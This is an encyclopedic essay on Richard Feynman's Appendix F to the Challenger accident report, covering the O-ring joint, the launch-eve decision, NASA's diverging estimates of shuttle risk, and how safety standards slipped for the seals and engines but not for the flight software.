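# Feynman's Challenger appendix on shuttle reliability and its use in AI safety arguments

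## The Challenger accident and how the appendix came to be written

NASA, the US space agency, had been flying the partly reusable space shuttle since 1981 when it lost Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. The American physicist Richard Feynman, a Nobel laureate at the California Institute of Technology, served on the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers. That year he wrote a short report on the shuttle's safety, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, which became Appendix F to the commission's report. In it he asked why NASA's managers rated the chance of losing a shuttle about a thousand times lower than working engineers did, and how NASA came to accept widely known faults as safe. Writers on AI safety have since cited the appendix as a warning about developers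 who vouch for the safety of their own systems.

### The shuttle and its booster joint

A shuttle on the launch pad had three main parts. The crew rode in the orbiter, a winged craft with three engines at its tail. Those engines burned liquid hydrogen and oxygen from a large external tank, which NASA discarded on every flight. A solid rocket booster on each side of the tank burned for the first two minutes and then fell into the sea for recovery and reuse. The Mercury, Gemini and Apollo crews had ridden liquid-fuel rockets. NASA chose solid ones for the shuttle mainly because it expected them to cost less to develop, according to the Commission's *Report to the President* (1986). The company Morton Thiokol built the boosters in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work.

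Each booster's motor was shipped to Florida in four segments, which crews at Kennedy Space Center stacked. At each joint between these segments, called a "field joint", the rim of the upper segment (the tang) fit into a U-shaped channel (the clevis) on the segment below. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick and some 37 feet around, sealed the joint, with the second as a backup in case the first leaked. Putty on the inner side was meant to keep burning gas off the rubber. At ignition, the gas was supposed to push the putty outward, compressing the air ahead of it and forcing the first O-ring into the gap it had to seal.

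In practice, the joint was about three times as thick as the half-inch steel wall on either side, so when the pressure rose the wall bowed outward while the joint resisted, which pried the tang and clevis apart. Engineers called this joint rotation and knew of it before the first shuttle flew. The Rogers Commission calculated that the gap at the first O-ring widened by up to 0.029 inches. It began to widen at ignition, widened fastest after 200 to 300 milliseconds and had stopped by about 600. In that time the rubber, compressed since assembly, had to spring back far enough to stay in contact with the steel. This is an unusual use of an O-ring. In a car engine, for example, the gap stays the same width. Feynman (1987) recalled that when Thiokol asked the rubber's manufacturer for advice, the manufacturer replied that O-rings were not meant for such use and that it had no advice to give.

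Rubber springs back more slowly when cold, and in the Commission's tests an O-ring at 75°F was five times more responsive than one at 30°F. A tight fit also made it harder for the ring to seal. In the joint that failed, the tang and clevis were probably only 0.004 inches apart, which pressed the ring against all three walls of its groove and left no room for gas to get behind it and push it into place. In small-scale tests with that spacing, the ring failed to seal at 25°F and sealed consistently without a leak only once the temperature reached 55°F.

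On earlier flights, hot gas had burned away parts of the O-rings (erosion) and leaked past them, leaving soot behind (blow-by). The design did not allow for either problem, but NASA kept flying the shuttle.

### The night before the launch

NASA had a formal four-level procedure for catching such problems, the Flight Readiness Review. Contractors first certified their hardware in writing (Level IV), then project managers at the NASA centres reviewed it (Level III), followed by the shuttle programme manager in Houston (Level II). About two weeks before launch, a NASA associate administrator chaired the final conference (Level I). The Level I review for Challenger's flight, the shuttle's 25th, took place on 15 January 1986. The Rogers Commission found no mention of O-ring problems in several inches of paper from the whole chain of reviews.

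On 27 January forecasters predicted about 26°F for the next morning's launch. Thiokol's engineers spent the afternoon preparing charts, and at 8:45 that evening they joined a telephone conference with Marshall and Kennedy. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, argued that cold would harden the rubber and make it slower to seal. He later told the Commission that it would be like shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The best evidence came from a flight in January 1985, which had the coldest O-rings until then, at 53°F, and the worst blow-by. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F.

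The NASA managers on the line did not like the recommendation. Somebody pointed out that a flight in October 1985 had also leaked, at 75°F. They pressed Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he could not. George Hardy of Marshall said that the recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, objected that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. He also had two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, though in a test rig rather than a real joint.

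Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line but took thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing until they saw that they were not persuading anyone. Then Jerald Mason, the senior vice president, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers made the decision among themselves, and at about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launching.

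Lund later tried to explain the reversal to the Commission. Thiokol normally had to satisfy Marshall that the boosters were ready, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Feynman, questioning Boisjoly, pointed out why nobody could have met such a demand. Challenger's boosters had six field joints between them, and five of the six held the next day, so a "proof" that the cold would make the seals fail would have been wrong. The engineers had reason to expect more risk, but because they were asked for proof, that reason was given no weight.

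The flight record contained better evidence than anyone used. The Rogers Commission later reviewed the whole record and found erosion or blow-by on four of the 21 launches at 61°F or warmer, and on every launch below 61°F. The officials at Levels I and II never heard of the dispute. Mulloy regarded it as a Level III matter that Thiokol had resolved.

Challenger lifted off late in the morning of 28 January. The air was 36°F, and the coldest part of the lowest field joint on the right booster was about 28°F. Cameras recorded puffs of smoke from that joint between 0.678 and 2.5 seconds after ignition. The smoke then stopped, perhaps because debris from the burning fuel had temporarily plugged the leak. At about 58 seconds, a flame appeared in the same place. The burning gas breached the external tank, and the vehicle broke up at 73 seconds. All seven crew members died, including Christa McAuliffe,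 a schoolteacher NASA had chosen to fly as a civilian.

### Feynman on the Rogers Commission

President Reagan set up the Commission by executive order on 3 February, and it delivered a report dated 6 June. Its members included the astronauts Neil Armstrong and Sally Ride and an Air Force general, Donald Kutyna. They traced the accident to the seal and blamed a faulty design, "unacceptably sensitive" to temperature, dimensions, reuse and several other factors. They also judged the launch decision flawed. Managers had waived launch restrictions at the expense of safety, Marshall tended to keep serious problems to itself, and Thiokol's management had overruled its own engineers "to accommodate a major customer." Rogers noted in a covering letter that the Commission had not taken its mandate to require a detailed evaluation of the entire shuttle. Feynman's appendix covered some of what such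 an evaluation would have included.

Feynman got the job through William Graham, NASA's acting head and his former student. On 4 February, the day before the members first met, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which Caltech runs for NASA, briefed him on the shuttle at his request. He recorded scorched O-rings in the second line of his notes. That weekend Kutyna telephoned to say that he had been working on his carburettor and wondered what cold does to rubber seals. Feynman knew that cold makes them stiff, and he knew how cold the launch had been. He always credited Kutyna with the idea, but a 2013 BBC film traced it to Ride, who had quietly passed Kutyna some NASA test results on cold O-rings.

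On 10 February Allan McDonald of Thiokol told a closed session of the Commission that his company had first advised against launching and then changed its mind. The same day Feynman asked NASA how quickly the rubber recovers in the cold. NASA's answer described recovery over hours after a two-hour squeeze, but the seal had only fractions of a second. So at the next day's public hearing he pulled a piece of O-ring rubber out of NASA's model of the joint, squeezed it in a small clamp and put it in a glass of ice water. When he released the clamp, the rubber did not spring back. He had tried it that morning in Graham's office to be sure that it worked. The demonstration was weak evidence, because it involved no measurement and a material can be stiff in ice water without having caused an accident. But it showed a television audience the effect of cold on the rubber months before the Commission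 published its own test results.

Feynman preferred to talk to the people who did the work, without their managers if he could. At Kennedy he questioned the photograph analysts and the crew who had inspected the ice on the launch pad. At Marshall he asked about the main engines, even though they had worked perfectly on the day of the accident, because by then he wanted to know whether the gap between engineers and managers was limited to the boosters or existed throughout the programme. He found it again in the engines but not in the flight software. His report drew on these conversations, on the failure record of earlier solid rockets that the range safety officer Louis Ullian had compiled, on informal interviews with engineers at the engines' manufacturer, Rocketdyne, and on a JPL study of how civil and military authorities certify engines.

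### How the appendix reached print

Feynman sent the report to Alton Keel, the Commission's executive officer, who said he would show it to everybody. Feynman later discovered that Ride and another member, David Acheson, had not seen it. Keel explained that by "everybody" he had meant the staff, but the staff had not seen it either. Once the members received copies, they thought it contained a lot of good material, and some wanted it in the main report. Feynman settled for an appendix because the main report had a different style and he would have had to rewrite everything. Keel then crossed out whole sections, saying they repeated the main report.

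Meanwhile the commission members had agreed on nine recommendations. The day after their last meeting, Rogers proposed a tenth, which "strongly recommends" that the administration and the nation continue to support NASA. Feynman objected that the members had never discussed the question and that the President had not asked about it. The addition also reminded him of a NASA briefing paper on the seals that described the lack of a good second seal as "most critical" and, further down the same page, concluded that it was safe to keep flying. Rogers answered that the others had outvoted him by telephone. Feynman phoned three of them. Two seemed never to have heard of a tenth recommendation, and the third remembered it and saw nothing wrong with it.

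Feynman then telegraphed Rogers to take his signature off the report unless the tenth recommendation was dropped and his own text was printed unchanged from version 23 of the edited draft. Rogers and Keel asked Kutyna to persuade him. Kutyna began the call by saying he was on Feynman's side, then dutifully went through the arguments. One was that the others would drop the appendix too if Feynman held out, but this did not worry Feynman, because he could publish it himself. He eventually gave way on the tenth recommendation, which became a concluding thought, with "strongly recommends" changed to "urges." Keel rang back to ask for "strongly urges," but Feynman refused.

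This account is Feynman's own, from a lecture that Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science* printed in the autumn of 1987 and *Physics Today* reprinted as Feynman (1988). Feynman portrays Keel unfavorably, and a version from Keel or Rogers is hard to find, so the reasons for the delay and the cuts remain uncertain. Feynman bore no grudge against Rogers, whom he called a wonderful man, and admitted to having been a real problem for him. The published report has nine recommendations, and its contents page lists the appendix. The printed appendix refers readers to other parts of the Commission's report for the history of the readiness reviews, so Feynman or an editor had removed at least some of the overlap that bothered Keel.

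Appendix F extends the Commission's inquiry to engines and computers that had not failed, and it does not dispute the Commission's account of the accident. Feynman signed the main report after the compromise. The appendix is his work alone. His colleagues liked it but never debated it, so its estimates of risk carry only his authority. Journalists often call it a minority report, understandably, since news of the quarrel leaked before publication and, on the day of release, 9 June, The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour introduced Feynman as one of the Commission's most outspoken members. Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* also says that he threatened to resign, but in the telegram he threatened only to withhold his signature.

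## Why NASA's estimates of failure ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000

Feynman opened the appendix by reporting that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The engineers' figure rested partly on a count of failed rockets. He cited no calculation for the managers' figure, which he came across in a dispute about the boosters and again when he asked about the main engines.

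### Counting failed rockets

As range safety officer, Louis Ullian had to decide whether the shuttle should carry explosive charges that ground controllers could use to destroy it if it was falling towards a city. Feynman recalled in his 1987 lecture that senior NASA officials told Ullian to leave them off because the shuttle was so safe that it would never fall on one. Ullian had gone through the record of earlier rockets and found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. From that he estimated that the shuttle's risk of failure was about 1 in 100, which he thought was high enough to justify the charges. The officials answered that the risk was 1 in 100,000.

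The 1 in 25 failure rate includes the first few flights of new rockets, which often fail because of design errors that engineers then fix. In the appendix, Feynman wrote that he thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets. With special care in choosing and inspecting parts, NASA might get the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000 with the technology of the day. These rates are for a single rocket. The shuttle had two boosters, so even at 1 in 100 each, booster failures alone would destroy the shuttle on about one flight in 50.

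Only the 1 in 25 is a measurement, and the other steps are judgments. The discount for maturity has some later support. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) studied the Soviet Soyuz family and the American Atlas and Delta rockets, and found that the chance of losing a vehicle typically halved after about 40 flights. But the shuttle had flown only 24 times before Challenger. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), a NASA study that reconstructed the risk of past flights, found no appreciable improvement over the first 25, because NASA had not dealt with the main sources of risk. So Feynman's discount was, if anything, too large.

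NASA officials rejected Ullian's count because the rockets in it had carried no crew. They relied on a February 1985 safety analysis by NASA's Johnson Space Center, written because the agency wanted to launch plutonium power supplies on the shuttle for planetary missions. The center wrote that on a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." It added that crewed programmes relied on engineering judgment, while uncrewed ones used numerical probabilities.

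Feynman could not tell whether the first statement meant that success was nearly certain or that it ought to be. He granted that nobody could measure a risk of 1 in 100,000 from flights, since they would all succeed. But a much higher risk would fairly soon cause faults and near failures, and NASA had already had some. He also noted that the officials refused to estimate reliability from history and then appealed to NASA's history of success. Finally, he asked why the engineers' judgment differed so much from the managers' estimate if engineering judgment was to replace statistics.

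Jones (2018), of NASA's Ames Research Center, traces this preference for judgment to a decision during the Apollo programme to abandon risk analysis. NASA then designed the shuttle on the assumption that good engineering would make it very safe. It listed the ways parts could fail, but Hamlin, Canga and colleagues write in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* that such qualitative methods could not produce a robust estimate of the shuttle's reliability. The managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 is therefore unlikely to have come from NASA's safety analysis of the vehicle.

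### Estimates for the main engines

By early 1986 the shuttle's main engines had run for about 250,000 seconds, in flight and on test stands, and had failed seriously about 16 times. Thirteen failures came in the first half of that running time and three in the second, as engineers corrected faults in the new design. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so 250,000 seconds is 500 missions for one engine, and one surprise in that time is a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

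Each shuttle had three engines, which would raise the risk to about 1 in 167 if every surprise destroyed the vehicle. But some failures would affect only one engine, and the shuttle could abort its mission using the other two. Feynman therefore settled on 1 in 500 per mission as the lowest risk one could reasonably assume from unknown faults. Known faults that engineers had not yet fixed would add to that risk. His estimate assumed only one surprise, although there would have been six if the engines had kept failing at the rate of the previous 125,000 seconds.

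Other people's estimates of the engine risk differed by a factor of more than a thousand:

| Who made the estimate | Risk per mission from the main engines |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Feynman, for unknown faults alone | at least 1 in 500 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer from Caltech who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

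Engineers disagreed with each other as well as with managers. Rocketdyne's engineers estimated a probability of failure 10 times higher than NASA management's but 33 times lower than that of Marshall's engineers. The highest estimate came from the only person who worked for neither NASA nor Rocketdyne.

In the lecture, Feynman described how he had collected some of these numbers. He had asked to meet Marshall's engineers without their managers, but managers came too, with a 123-page briefing book, and after two hours they had covered 20 pages. To save time, Feynman asked whether engineers and managers disagreed about the engines as they had about the boosters. Judson Lovingood, a manager, said of course not, since he had trained as an engineer himself. Feynman then asked Lovingood and three engineers each to write down the chance that an engine failure would cause a flight to fail.

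All three engineers wrote, in different forms, about 1 in 200. Lovingood wrote that he could not quantify the chance of failure, and listed the studies and checks used to determine reliability. Feynman told him that he had "weaseled" and asked how confident he was after those studies. Lovingood said 100 percent and, when everybody stared at him, added "minus epsilon," a mathematician's term for a very small amount. Feynman asked how small epsilon was, and Lovingood said 1 in 100,000.

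This was a poll of four people, taken after an accident that may have made the engineers more pessimistic. Feynman also never explains why he gives the Marshall engineers' estimate as 1 in 300 in the appendix and about 1 in 200 in the lecture, but the difference hardly matters because Lovingood's figure is several hundred times lower than either. The engineers' worry was probably not just hindsight. Feynman heard that the people who worked on the engines had kept their fingers crossed on every flight, and that when they saw Challenger explode, they were all sure an engine had failed.

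### What 24 safe flights could prove

Before Challenger, managers could point to 24 flights without a loss, but this was only weak evidence for their figure of 1 in 100,000. If every flight carries a risk of 1 in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 0.99²⁴, or 79%. If the risk is 1 in 100,000, the chance is 99.98%. The record therefore favoured the managers' figure by only about 1.3 to 1. To show with 95% confidence that the risk was no higher than 1 in 100,000, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights in a row without a loss. With 24, it could rule out only risks above about 12%.

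A single loss, on the other hand, is very informative. The chance of 24 safe flights followed by a loss on the 25th is 0.79% at the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 and about 0.001% at the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, so the record is about 786 times more likely under the engineers' figure. Someone who was 99% sure of the managers' figure before the accident, with the engineers' as the only alternative, should have been about 11% sure of it afterward.

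However, the same record does not show that the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was right. If the risk per flight were 1 in 10, the chance of 24 safe flights and then a loss would be 0.80%, almost the same as at 1 in 100.

There was also a reason to distrust the managers' figure before any accident. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts calculate a very small risk, they give the probability of disaster on the condition that their argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

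P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The second half of the formula is the risk that remains because the experts may be wrong. If there was a 1% chance that the managers' reasoning was wrong, and the risk in that case was 1 in 100, the second half would come to 1 in 10,000, ten times the managers' entire estimate. The same chance of error would change the engineers' estimate much less. If the risk was 1 in 10 in the case where they were wrong, their estimate would rise from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 92.

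A 1% chance of error is a fair assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in the top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also discuss a safety study for a particle collider at Brookhaven, which put the risk of a planet-destroying accident below 2 in a billion per year. The study's argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, far larger than the risk it was meant to estimate. The collider ran for five years before two other researchers found a gap in its safety case.

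Mistakes can go in either direction, but when an estimate is already close to zero, nearly every alternative is higher. Ord and colleagues address the objection that nobody could ever show that anything is safe, because no argument is certain. They answer that a second, independent argument makes it less likely that all the arguments fail together. NASA's managers had no such support, since Ullian's count and their own engineers both contradicted them. The risk if the argument is wrong is usually the hardest number to estimate. For colliders it is mostly guesswork, but for the shuttle, the history of rockets provided a fairly good estimate.

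### The shuttle's later record

NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, a rate of about 1 in 68. The first was Challenger, and the second was Columbia in 2003, after insulating foam from the external tank punctured its wing. The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights is 39% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, and about one in a million if it is 1 in 100,000.

The 110 flights after Challenger are a fairer test of the two estimates than a record that includes Challenger, because nobody would have asked Feynman for his opinion without that accident. One of those 110 flights ended in the loss of the shuttle. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 implies 1.1 expected losses, while the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 implies about a 0.1% chance of even one. However, the shuttle was safer when it returned to flight in 1988 with redesigned boosters, so these flights cannot show how dangerous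 the earlier ones were.

After Challenger, NASA eventually adopted probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts combine the failure rates of parts with the possible chains of events to estimate the risk for a whole mission. In 2009, Hamlin and colleagues reported a risk of 1 in 85 per mission, with a range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. They noted that this agreed well with the two losses in 129 flights up to then, though the analysts already knew about both losses when they built the model. Catastrophic failure of a main engine contributed 1 in 652 and of a solid rocket motor 1 in 1,530. The largest contributor, at 1 in 277, was a small meteoroid or piece of orbital debris hitting the orbiter. Feynman had not studied the orbiter's structure or the external tank, and Columbia was fatally damaged when foam from the tank struck the orbiter.

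Hamlin's 2011 study then applied the modern model to earlier flights. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) cites the study's estimate of the risk for the first flight as 1 in 12, and Benjamin and colleagues give the next figure in the series as 1 in 10. An earlier newspaper report, relayed in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011), put the risk at 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16, including Challenger's.

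If these figures are right, the engineers were also too optimistic about the early flights, by a factor of about ten, but they seem to have judged the engines well. Orr quotes a list of first-flight risks that includes a 1 in 240 chance of an engine catastrophe in which the ejection seats failed to save the crew. That is between the two figures Feynman reports from Marshall's engineers. The bigger dangers were a leaking booster joint burning through the adjacent tank and foam hitting the wing. Benjamin and colleagues observe that tests of separate subsystems tend to miss such interactions.

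The 1 in 10 figure is a model's estimate. At that risk, NASA had only an 8% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss, so either NASA was lucky or the estimate is somewhat too high for the early flights.

John Shannon, who managed the shuttle programme in 2011, said of the true risk that "there was no way to know at the time." This is partly right. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that a detailed analysis done without the knowledge gained from the two accidents would have put the risk of the first flight at 1 in 42, compared with 1 in 12 when that knowledge is included. Just before Challenger, the actual risk was about five times what such an analysis would have found. A careful analyst would therefore have missed most of the danger, but would still have arrived at a figure thousands of times higher than the managers' 1 in 100,000. One early forecast, by Weatherwax, put the risk at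 1 in 35. Another, by Wiggins, ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and even its lowest estimate was ten times the managers' figure.

The redesign after Challenger cut the shuttle's risk by about 40%. Later in the 1990s, to comply with a federal directive, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam. More debris then began to strike the orbiter, which raised the total risk by about 80%. During this period, in October 2000, NASA's administrator Daniel Goldin gave the risk of a major failure as 1 in 200. *The Improbability Scale* (Ritchie, 2005) quotes him as hoping to reach 1 in 10,000 and eventually 1 in 1,000,000, about as safe as an airliner. NASA lost Columbia a little over two years after Goldin gave his estimate. By the end of the programme, NASA's own estimate was 1 in 90.

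### Why the managers gave such a low figure

Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' low estimate. They may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's perfection to secure funding. Or they may have sincerely believed the estimate, in which case they and their engineers were hardly communicating.

In the lecture Feynman combined the two explanations. After the Moon landings NASA had a large organisation to keep busy, and to win over Congress it exaggerated how cheap the shuttle would be, how often it would fly and how much science it would produce. Its leaders then preferred not to hear about the engineers' difficulties, because it was easier to be "honest" with Congress if they did not know. He called this only a theory, and admitted that many people had told him why it was wrong but that he could not remember their reasons.

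Lovingood, at least, may have meant 1 in 100,000 as an expression of confidence rather than an estimate. He first said that he could not quantify the risk, which was close to NASA's official position in 1985. He gave the number only when pressed, after he had already said 100 percent.

Whether or not the managers believed their figure, Feynman thought its worst consequence was to encourage ordinary citizens to fly, as if the shuttle were as safe as an airliner. He thought astronauts, like test pilots, should know their risks. He believed that Christa McAuliffe, the schoolteacher on Challenger, was closer to knowing the true risk than NASA's management would have people think, and he honoured her courage.

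Feynman concluded that for a technology to succeed, "reality must take precedence over public relations, for nature cannot be fooled." He wanted NASA to be realistic about costs and to propose only flight schedules it had a reasonable chance of meeting, even if the government then refused to support the shuttle. He thought that because NASA was asking citizens for their money, it owed them frank information so that they could decide how to spend it.

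## How safety standards weakened for the seals and engines but not for the software

Before each flight, managers at a Flight Readiness Review had to justify accepting known faults, and a low estimate of risk was not enough by itself. Feynman studied their reasons and found that the standards for the boosters and main engines had slipped gradually, often through arguments that sounded logical, while the standards for the flight software had not.

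### The seals and the "safety factor of three"

Reviewers often argued that an O-ring problem was acceptable because earlier shuttles had flown with it and come back. When the blow-by got worse, they accepted more of it, since the shuttle had survived that too. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The damage also varied between flights and joints, and nobody knew why. In the 1987 lecture, Feynman described one or two seals in five leaking, and only some of the time, so the next leak could easily be worse by chance.

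Feynman particularly objected to how officials justified launching Challenger despite the erosion seen on the cold flight of January 1985, a flight that Thiokol's engineers cited as a reason not to launch. Hot gas had burned one of the rings to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, engineers had found that a ring failed only when they cut it a full radius deep. The officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three."

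A safety factor is the load a part can bear without damage, divided by the largest load expected in use. An engineer might design a bridge to carry three times its expected traffic before any beam cracks or permanently bends, in case the traffic is heavier than planned or the steel has hidden flaws. If ordinary traffic then cracks a beam one-third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. Likewise, the O-rings were designed not to erode, so any erosion meant that an ordinary flight had put more load on them than they could bear without damage.

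The officials' figure measured how much more rubber a ring burned to a third of its radius could lose before it failed that particular test. This was a safety margin only if the next flight could not burn the ring three times as deep, and nobody understood the erosion well enough to rule that out. The figure also covered only failure by erosion, and blow-by had shown that gas could get past a ring that had eroded only partly or not at all. Challenger's joint began to smoke within a second of ignition, which looks more like a cold ring that failed to seal than one that slowly burned through.

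### The erosion model

NASA's briefing paper on the seals cited an "analysis of existing data" as evidence that the shuttle was safe to fly. Feynman asked about this analysis and learned that it was a computer model of how much rubber would burn away.

The model had two steps. The first calculated how much heat a jet of hot gas would deliver where it struck the ring, and Feynman thought the physics of this step reasonable. The second converted heat into lost rubber, using data on a similar material. On a logarithmic plot those data seemed to lie along a straight line, which implies a power law:

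erosion = constant × heat^0.58

The 0.58 was the slope of the line that fitted best, and no theory of how rubber burns predicted it. The analysts then adjusted other numbers until the model gave the erosion they had already seen, one-third of the radius. Feynman wrote that there was "nothing much so wrong with this as believing the answer!"

According to the formula, doubling the heat makes the erosion about 1.5 times as deep, so going from one-third of the ring's radius to the full radius would take more than six times the heat. But the data points were scattered by up to a factor of two above and below the formula's line, so heat predicted to burn one-third of the radius could have burned two-thirds. In that case, doubling the heat would be enough to burn the full radius.

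Nobody could rule out a doubling of the heat, because the strength of the jet depended on holes that formed unpredictably in the putty. One condition of the approval in the briefing paper was a leak test of the joints at a pressure of 200 pounds. The Rogers Commission later found that this test was itself making holes in the putty.

### How NASA certified cracked turbine blades

The main engines had a better reputation than the boosters, and Feynman thought their engineering was generally of high quality. But NASA developed them in an unusual order. Engineers usually design an aircraft engine from the bottom up. They test the materials first, then individual parts such as bearings, and assemble the whole engine only when they understand how each part can fail. Most mistakes turn up early, when they are cheap to fix.

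NASA designed the shuttle engine and put it together all at once, with relatively little study of its parts beforehand. When blades cracked in one of its pumps, the cause could have been flawed material, the oxygen around them, the heat of starting and stopping, or vibration at certain speeds. To find out, engineers had to run complete engines and risk losing them. Even a simple fix, such as a new shape for the turbine housing, might require a redesign of the whole engine. NASA had wanted each engine to last for 55 missions, but at the time of the accident crews had to replace the high-pressure oxygen pump every five or six missions and had been replacing the fuel pump every three or four.

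The turbine blades of the fuel pump are Feynman's most detailed example of a weakening standard. NASA had adopted a rule from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies civil aircraft. Under this rule, NASA could approve an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines each ran twice that long without failing. NASA originally hoped to approve engines for 10 missions, so each sample had to last for 20.

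The rule already had a weakness, because the samples would naturally be the two engines that had run longest, known as the "fleet leaders." If a third engine failed early, those two would be a poor guide to the danger. Feynman thought the safe limit in that case was half the running time of the engine that failed early.

NASA first stopped applying the rule to whole engines because crews replaced so many of their parts. Instead, it approved a pump if two sample pumps had run for twice the required time, and it no longer required that time to cover 10 missions. Turbine blades then began to crack. The FAA's rule had an extra safety margin because the agency counted a cracked blade as a failure, even though the blade could run for some time before it broke.

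To compare tests at different power levels, engineers assumed that blades took twice as long to crack at 104% power, the level used on most flights, as at the full power of 109%. Nobody had studied how much error this introduced. The earliest cracks had appeared at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA then set that as the limit for all such blades.

Anyone who objected that the safety factor of two had disappeared received an answer. One turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, and half of that was 1,900, so a limit of 1,375 was more cautious than the old rule required. Feynman replied that "we have fooled ourselves in three ways":

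- The 3,800-second turbine was a single sample, and not the fleet leader. Two others that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them, out of 59 in each.
- NASA had replaced a rule of twice the running time with a rule of equal time.
- The limit was the time at which inspectors had found a crack, and the crack could have formed earlier. The last inspection without cracks was at 1,100 seconds, and recent experiments had produced cracks at 1,150.

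About two-thirds of the blade sets tested beyond 1,375 seconds had cracked. Feynman's reasoning suggests a limit of half that time, which would have allowed fewer than three 500-second missions at 104% power, whereas NASA's limit allowed five. One of Challenger's engines would have been very close to the limit by the end of its flight.

The last step was to redefine failure as a completely broken blade, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Cracks took time to grow, so crews could inspect the blades between flights and replace any that had cracked, which turned a safety problem into a maintenance problem.

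Feynman conceded that the argument about slow-growing cracks "may in fact be true." Three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades, and no blade had broken. But he doubted that anyone knew cracks always grew slowly enough. The FAA was considering a rule that would give credit for the time a crack takes to grow, but only for thoroughly tested materials and well-understood conditions, and the shuttle engine had neither. Engineers had also reshaped, hardened and insulated the blades as a possible cure, and the new blades had not cracked so far. No main engine destroyed a shuttle in 135 flights, but if the new blades solved the problem, those flights did not test the argument about slow cracks.

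The House Committee on Science and Technology, in its *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), broadly agreed with Feynman's criticism of fleet leaders. It found that NASA regularly broke the rule of two by approving individual engine parts for flight after they had run for more than half as long as the two fleet leaders. The committee asked NASA to consider reserving 109% engine power for emergencies, as some of the agency's own officials wanted.

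### Why the flight software was different

The shuttle's computers controlled the whole ascent and most of the descent, using more than 250,000 lines of code. Four identical computers ran the same program on the same sensor readings, and their results had to match at regular checks. If one disagreed or answered late, the system removed it and the flight continued. If a second failed, the crew would cancel the rest of the mission and land with the remaining two. A fifth, independent computer held only the programs for ascent and descent, and could control the descent if more than two of the main four failed.

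This arrangement protected the crew against broken hardware much better than against programming errors. An error in the code would cause all four main computers to make the same mistake at once, so the code itself had to be right. Programmers checked each new line, then each section, then larger and larger combinations up to the complete system. A separate group then took an adversarial attitude and tested the software as if they were a customer who had just received it.

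The programmers treated any error the testers found at that stage as very serious and traced how it had arisen. This had happened only about six times in the history of the program. The testing was meant to check whether the programmers had already made the software safe, not to make it safe, so every error that reached the testers counted as a failure. NASA had come to take nearly the opposite attitude to the turbine blades, accepting cracks because inspectors could find them.

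Feynman judged the software checking to be "of the highest quality" and saw no sign of the gradual self-deception he had found with the seals and engines. Managers had recently suggested cutting the tests, which they considered expensive and unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history. He thought NASA should refuse, because a small change in one part of a program can cause errors in another. He recommended that NASA save money by requesting fewer software changes instead.

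In the lecture, Feynman called the avionics, the shuttle's computers and the equipment connected to them, "completely satisfactory." The appendix criticizes some of that equipment. Some temperature sensors kept failing, but NASA was still using them 18 months later, when two failed at once and it had to call off a launch. It used the same type again on a later flight. The small jets that turned the shuttle in space also had a long history of failures. The computers could switch to another jet when one did not fire, but Feynman wanted NASA to fix the jets.

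Programmers can make software fail in a simulator without destroying anything, whereas testing an engine to failure may destroy it. Some of the difference in standards may therefore come from the technology rather than from better management.

### Did managers ignore their engineers?

Feynman theorized that managers had lost touch with their engineers and preferred not to hear about problems. But he found that the two groups communicated well about the software.

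Feynman had seen the same lack of contact between a manager and his workers at Kennedy. The manager in charge of assembling the boosters said he had reprimanded workers for using too much pressure to squeeze a booster segment back into a round shape. The foreman knew nothing about a reprimand, and the manager had never spoken to the workers directly. They had followed the manual, which told them to tighten a nut after reaching the maximum pressure, and tightening it raised the pressure further.

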